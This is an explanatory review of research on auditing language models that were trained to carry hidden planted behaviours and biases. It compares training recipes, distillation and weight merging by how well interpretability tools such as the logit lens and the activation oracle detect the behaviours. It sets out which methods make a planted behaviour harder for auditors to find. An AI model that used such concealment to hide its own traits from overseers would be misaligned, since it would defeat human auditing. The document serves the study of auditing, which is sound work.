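A tool may find a behaviour more easily in a model that shows it more often. AuditBench found large differences between training configurations but did not match the models' rates of target behaviour, so how often each model showed the behaviour could explain some of the differences.

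Szablewski and colleagues measured how often each model showed the behaviour on 435 prompts that should trigger it, using a language model to judge one response to each. They then adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data until the recipes for each behaviour gave similar rates on a separate set of prompts. The recipes needed very different amounts of data. For the Italian food behaviour on OLMo, DPO with unrelated data took 256 examples, while integrated training used the full set of about 378,000.

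The final rates were around 30% for cakes, 12% for Italian food and 77% for submarines. Almost all the models came within six percentage points of the integrated model for the same behaviour. That is close for submarines but less so for Italian food, where OLMo's highest rate (14.5%) was more than 50% higher than its lowest (9.2%).

The models in the main results rarely showed their behaviour on other subjects, averaging 0.14% of the time across 1,000 general prompts. An investigator who saw only ordinary answers to unrelated prompts could hardly ever guess the behaviour, except with the submarine models trained on documents, which the main results leave out.

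### Which recipes hide a behaviour

Large differences remained after matching. The next table shows logit lens results for OLMo. Szablewski and colleagues applied the lens to the difference between each model and a reference model without the behaviour, then measured how much probability it gave to words that a judge considered relevant. Each value is the highest among the three layers tested.

| Recipe | Cakes (%) | Italian food (%) | Submarines (%) |
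|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.20 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| DPO, mixed with unrelated data | 0.03 | 1.9 | 9.5 |
| DPO alone | 0.07 | 0.9 | 20.8 |
| Transcripts, mixed | 0.01 | 0.1 | 16.2 |
| Transcripts alone | 0.04 | 0.1 | 68.7 |
| Documents, mixed | 2.1 | 0.1 | – |
| Documents alone | 2.4 | 0.04 | – |

The ranking of recipes depends on the behaviour. Documents gave the most readable cake models and some of the least readable Italian-food models. Integrated training gave the least readable submarine models and the most readable Italian-food models. Many of the small values may be noise, since judges also found "relevant" words in models trained for a different behaviour. The differences in the submarine column are too large to be noise.

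Integrated models were more consistently hard to read with two other tools, steering and the activation oracle, where the integrated model usually scored lowest or second lowest for its behaviour on both OLMo and Gemma. Apart from that, the ranking often changed with the base model. The rankings on the two base models were similar for Italian food but quite different for cakes.

The source of the training data mattered too. When the researchers replaced adapted submarine examples with newly generated ones and matched the rate again, the behaviour generally became harder to find. The order of the data made little difference, with three orders giving similar scores for nearly every cake recipe. However, most tools did badly on the cake models whatever the order, which left little room for the scores to vary, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the test on another behaviour.

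Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons on OLMo, it substantially lowered the activation oracle's accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times. This seems to contradict Minder and colleagues, who attributed concealment of the behaviour to mixing, but they did not hold the strength of the behaviour constant. In the *Lottery*, a model trained on mixed data sometimes needed more examples of the behaviour to reach the same rate. The mixed DPO model for cakes was trained on about 6,750 such examples and the unmixed one on about 2,690. Some of the concealment that Minder and colleagues found may therefore have come from a weaker behaviour. The studies also used different tools and different unrelated data, so this explanation isn't certain.

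### Students that learn from other models

In *distillation*, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's answers. Szablewski and colleagues used one model from each of the seven recipes as a teacher, plus an ordinary model instructed to show the behaviour. They paired OLMo teachers with Gemma students and vice versa, because a student with the same base model as its teacher can pick up the teacher's traits from answers that seem unrelated to those traits. For each teacher, they trained one student with unrelated data and one without. Eight teachers, three behaviours, two base models and two kinds of data make 96 students.

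The activation oracle's accuracy was 41.1% on the directly trained models but 16.3% on their students, even though the researchers had matched each student's target-behaviour rate to its teacher's. Accuracy was lower on the students for every behaviour and both base models, by 5.3 to 55.0 points.

Accuracy was 28.9% for students of transcript-trained teachers, 21.7% for students of document-trained teachers and 5.6% for students of DPO teachers. The students' own training method can't explain these differences, because all of them learned by imitating transcripts. Students evidently learn more from the teacher's answers than the behaviour itself. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that purpose-made training data has an unnatural style, which makes directly trained models easier to interpret. A student instead learns the behaviour from answers in the teacher's usual style.

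A behaviour that is hard to find isn't necessarily realistic. The students also learned their behaviour in a short period of extra training, and nobody has a set of models with known, naturally occurring faults to compare them with. There is more reason to think integrated training is realistic, because it follows what a developer actually did.

### Damage outside the planted behaviour

Models matched on one rate can still differ in other ways. In *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from Arcadia Alignment published in June 2026, Daniel Tan and colleagues argued that training a behaviour into a model often damages it in unrelated ways. They tested models from three collections, including AuditBench. Most had less coherent preferences than their base models, and many followed instructions less well, even when their general knowledge had barely declined.

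Some AuditBench models also repeated material from their training documents about the fictional PRISM-4 without being asked. Tan and colleagues collected 18,584 responses from Qwen-based versions without telling the models that they were PRISM-4, and 15.2% of the responses mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker. When asked what had inspired the author of a book, one model credited PRISM-4's communication patterns. An auditor could learn a lot from these mentions, but a model whose fault arose naturally would have no such documents to repeat.

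An AuditBench developer replied to the note that the Qwen models were a sideline and that the main results came from Llama models. The developer also said that the Qwen models' reported broken reasoning arose because the team had deliberately trained them without reasoning. Another commenter thought most of the other evidence was weak, because a model trained to be poetic or flattering should be expected to follow precise instructions less well. On this view, the planted behaviours are too conspicuous for a good test of auditing, but the models aren't broken.

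*How to train your model organism* sets out checks for this concern. A model should show its behaviour when the trigger is present and not otherwise. It should also keep its base model's general knowledge, measured by the multiple-choice test MMLU, and its conversational quality, measured by MT-Bench. The last two checks measure naturalness. In one, a language model classifies worked solutions to maths problems as written by the base model or the altered one, and 50% accuracy is no better than chance. The other uses Minder's method to count words that reveal the subject of the training.

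The paper applies these checks to 80 of Pando's models, the car-buying models that were not trained to give explanations. It also describes using DPO to retrain each one from the same base model on the same rule. The table gives averages for the simplest and the most complex rules.

| Check | Base model | Released, one field | Released, four fields | Retrained, one field | Retrained, four fields |
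|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (%) | 57.6 | 56.2 | 54.6 | 56.8 | 55.2 |
| Quality in conversation (out of 10) | 7.5 | 6.7 | 5.9 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Solutions told apart from the base model's (%) | 50 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 53.0 | 57.6 |
| Words revealing the training (%) | 0 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The released models were noticeably worse in conversation and easy to recognize from their reasoning. Retraining fixed much of this. All values in the last row are near zero, so narrow training doesn't always leave the traces that Minder and colleagues found.

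### Capability and the logit lens

Nine methods were then run on both versions of all 80 models, following Pando's procedure. With the logit lens, rules tended to become easier to recover in the models that regained the most general knowledge and conversational ability. Changes in the four measures of capability and naturalness accounted for 25% of the variation in the lens's improvement, beyond what the depth of the rule explained.

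One retrained model shows how this could happen. Its rule used a car's brand, price and number of seats, and usually rejected BMWs. In the released version, "BMW" had an average rank of about 23 among the lens's words for rejected BMWs. After retraining, it moved up to about 8, and it no longer appeared among the words for accepted BMWs. The auditor had usually described a rule based only on price. With the new readings, the auditor included the brand in four of five runs, and average accuracy rose from 56% to 76%.

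Comparing changes in the same model avoids confusing the effect of capability with that of rule complexity. Among the released models, nearly every method did better on the more capable ones, even a method that used only ten of the model's answers. Capability couldn't have helped that method, because the ten answers all followed the rule. The cause was that some rules are simpler than their depth suggests. When both branches of a question lead to the same answer, the question has no effect, so the rule is easier to work out and to plant without damaging the model. Controlling for this largely removed the correlations. In the comparison of changes, the ten-answer method's performance showed no relationship with capability, so rule complexity probably doesn't explain the logit-lens result.

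The result doesn't extend to interpretability tools in general. Circuit tracing also showed a relationship, mainly with the count of revealing words, but the relationship was less robust. For RelP, the most accurate tool in Pando, better conversation was associated with a smaller improvement, though this was not statistically significant after correcting for the nine methods tested.

### Whether both findings can hold

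Szablewski and colleagues found that integrated training, the most realistic of their recipes, often hides a behaviour. *How to train your model organism* found that less damaged models can be easier to read, and reported the same for 19 of the *Lottery*'s OLMo models. Among those with the same behaviour, the logit lens found more relevant words in models with better general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76) and better conversational ability (0.61).

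The disagreement is partly about what "realistic" means. Arcadia's note distinguishes between acquiring a behaviour in a realistic way and producing a model that is otherwise realistic to work with. Integrated training is meant to make the acquisition realistic, while the checks on knowledge, conversation and reasoning mostly measure how realistic the model is otherwise.

The tools were also used differently. The correlations of 0.76 and 0.61 are for the logit lens applied to a model on its own. When the lens reads the difference from a reference model, they fall to 0.16 and 0.01. For the activation oracle they are slightly negative, with or without a reference. The five submarine models in the main results show both patterns at once:

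| Recipe | General knowledge (base = 1) | Lens on the difference (%) | Lens on the model alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 1.000 | 3.4 | 0.081 |
| DPO alone | 0.996 | 20.8 | 0.054 |
| DPO, mixed | 0.995 | 9.5 | 0.051 |
| Transcripts alone | 0.978 | 68.7 | 0.024 |
| Transcripts, mixed | 0.921 | 16.2 | 0.024 |

The integrated model is the hardest to read with a reference and the easiest without one. These findings are compatible. Subtracting a reference exposes what training added, and integrated training apparently adds less that stands out. Without a reference, the lens reads everything in the activations, where a damaged model's behaviour may be less clear.

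But "easiest" means little in the last column, where every value is below 0.1%. These readings come from the middle layer, and Szablewski and colleagues found that no reading from that layer exceeded their noise estimate when they used the lens without a reference. Some of the relevant words may also come from the prompts or from OLMo itself, since "ships", "defenders" and "Buccane" (the start of "buccaneer") appear in all five models. The DPO models do produce more words beginning with "sub", perhaps because of the planted behaviour, or perhaps because they stay closer to OLMo, whose activations might yield such words anyway. Running the lens on OLMo without any planted behaviour would help settle this.

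The retrained Pando models are therefore better evidence that damage can hide a behaviour, because the models in each pair share the same rule and the outcome measured is whether an auditor can predict a model's answers. Even so, the effect may not be general. The same paper plants three biases in medical models based on Llama 3.1 8B and uses the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for changes between layers, to audit 163 models that reliably show their bias. For a bias towards low doses for Asian patients, the lens revealed more relevant words in models with better medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). For biases concerning women and young patients, it revealed fewer in models that were better at conversation (−0.40 and −0.49).

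### What a failure on an easy model shows

Zhong and colleagues argued that a tool that fails on Pando's simple models is unlikely to succeed in a real audit. The retraining results weaken that argument for the logit lens. Its task in Pando was easy, but the models were damaged in a way that a deployed model probably wouldn't be, and that damage may have caused some of the logit lens's failures.

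The argument mostly holds for the other tools. Sparse autoencoders also tended to do better on models that recovered more, but not by enough to rule out chance, and one of Pando's own results suggests the opposite. The logit lens did unusually well on 60 models that Zhong and colleagues had trained partly on web text. *How to train your model organism* checked three models of that kind and found that they were among the worst in conversation, scoring 4.6 or 4.7 out of 10, although their general knowledge was close to the base model's. Poor conversational ability alone evidently doesn't stop the logit lens from working.

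Success on an easy model is at least as hard to generalize. A tool that finds a narrowly trained behaviour by comparing the model with a reference may have found the kind of trace that Minder and colleagues describe. Auditors of new commercial models also often lack a suitable reference. In the submarine model trained on transcripts alone, the logit lens put 68.7% of its probability on relevant words with a reference and 0.024% without one.

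### Remedies and their costs

Mixing in unrelated data is the easiest remedy and the most disputed. Minder and colleagues recommend using as much as possible without losing the planted behaviour. *How to train your model organism* advises against mixing in chat data without a specific reason, because models also learn its style. In its medical models, mixing made the reasoning easier to recognize in all six comparisons. With one chat dataset that contained many lists, the share of reasoning with bullet points rose from 2.4% to 11.1%. These models had hardly any of Minder's traces to begin with, so mixing had few to remove. Mixing might be worth the change in style for a model that does have them, though among the *Lottery*'s cake models trained on documents, the mixed version had slightly more revealing words than the unmixed one.

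The paper recommends DPO over imitation because DPO preserves more of the base model's abilities, although it needs more careful tuning. The standard settings were enough for all 20 of the simplest Pando rules but only seven of the 20 most complex. For the medical models, the researchers had to add a second term to the training objective that directly rewards the preferred answer. Without this term, models with the age bias gave the biased answer 17% of the time instead of 63%, and 43% of their responses contained no usable answer.

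After training, one can also move the weights part of the way back towards the base model:

W = (1 − q) · W(base) + q · W(trained)

With q = 1 the model stays as trained, and with q = 0 the behaviour is gone. In one model with the age bias, the behaviour was about as frequent at q = 0.8 as before merging, but at 0.6 and below it was too rare to count as planted. As q fell, medical accuracy rose from 82% towards 97% of the base model's. Merging takes no further training, but each merged model needs testing, and only 58 of the 315 showed their bias reliably enough. Some came from models that had failed the same test before merging. The average gain was also modest. On a combined score where 1 means indistinguishable from the base model, merging raised the DPO models from 0.958 to 0.970 for the age bias and by less for the other two biases.

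Integrated training requires the original data and a rerun of a whole training stage, so outside researchers can't use it on most commercial models. Distillation from a DPO teacher hides the behaviour at least as well with much less compute. The activation oracle's accuracy was 6.0% on students of ordinary DPO teachers and 10.8% on integrated models. But distillation requires training a teacher first and a second base model for the student, and one of the 96 students was incoherent.

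In its note, Arcadia warns against treating checks like these as targets, since a model could pass them all and still be unnatural in some unmeasured way. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models made in many ways, with matched and published target-behaviour rates. That would show whether a tool's success depends on the recipe, but it would be expensive. Using seven recipes on two base models for each of AuditBench's 14 behaviours would require 196 models, even with only one seed each.
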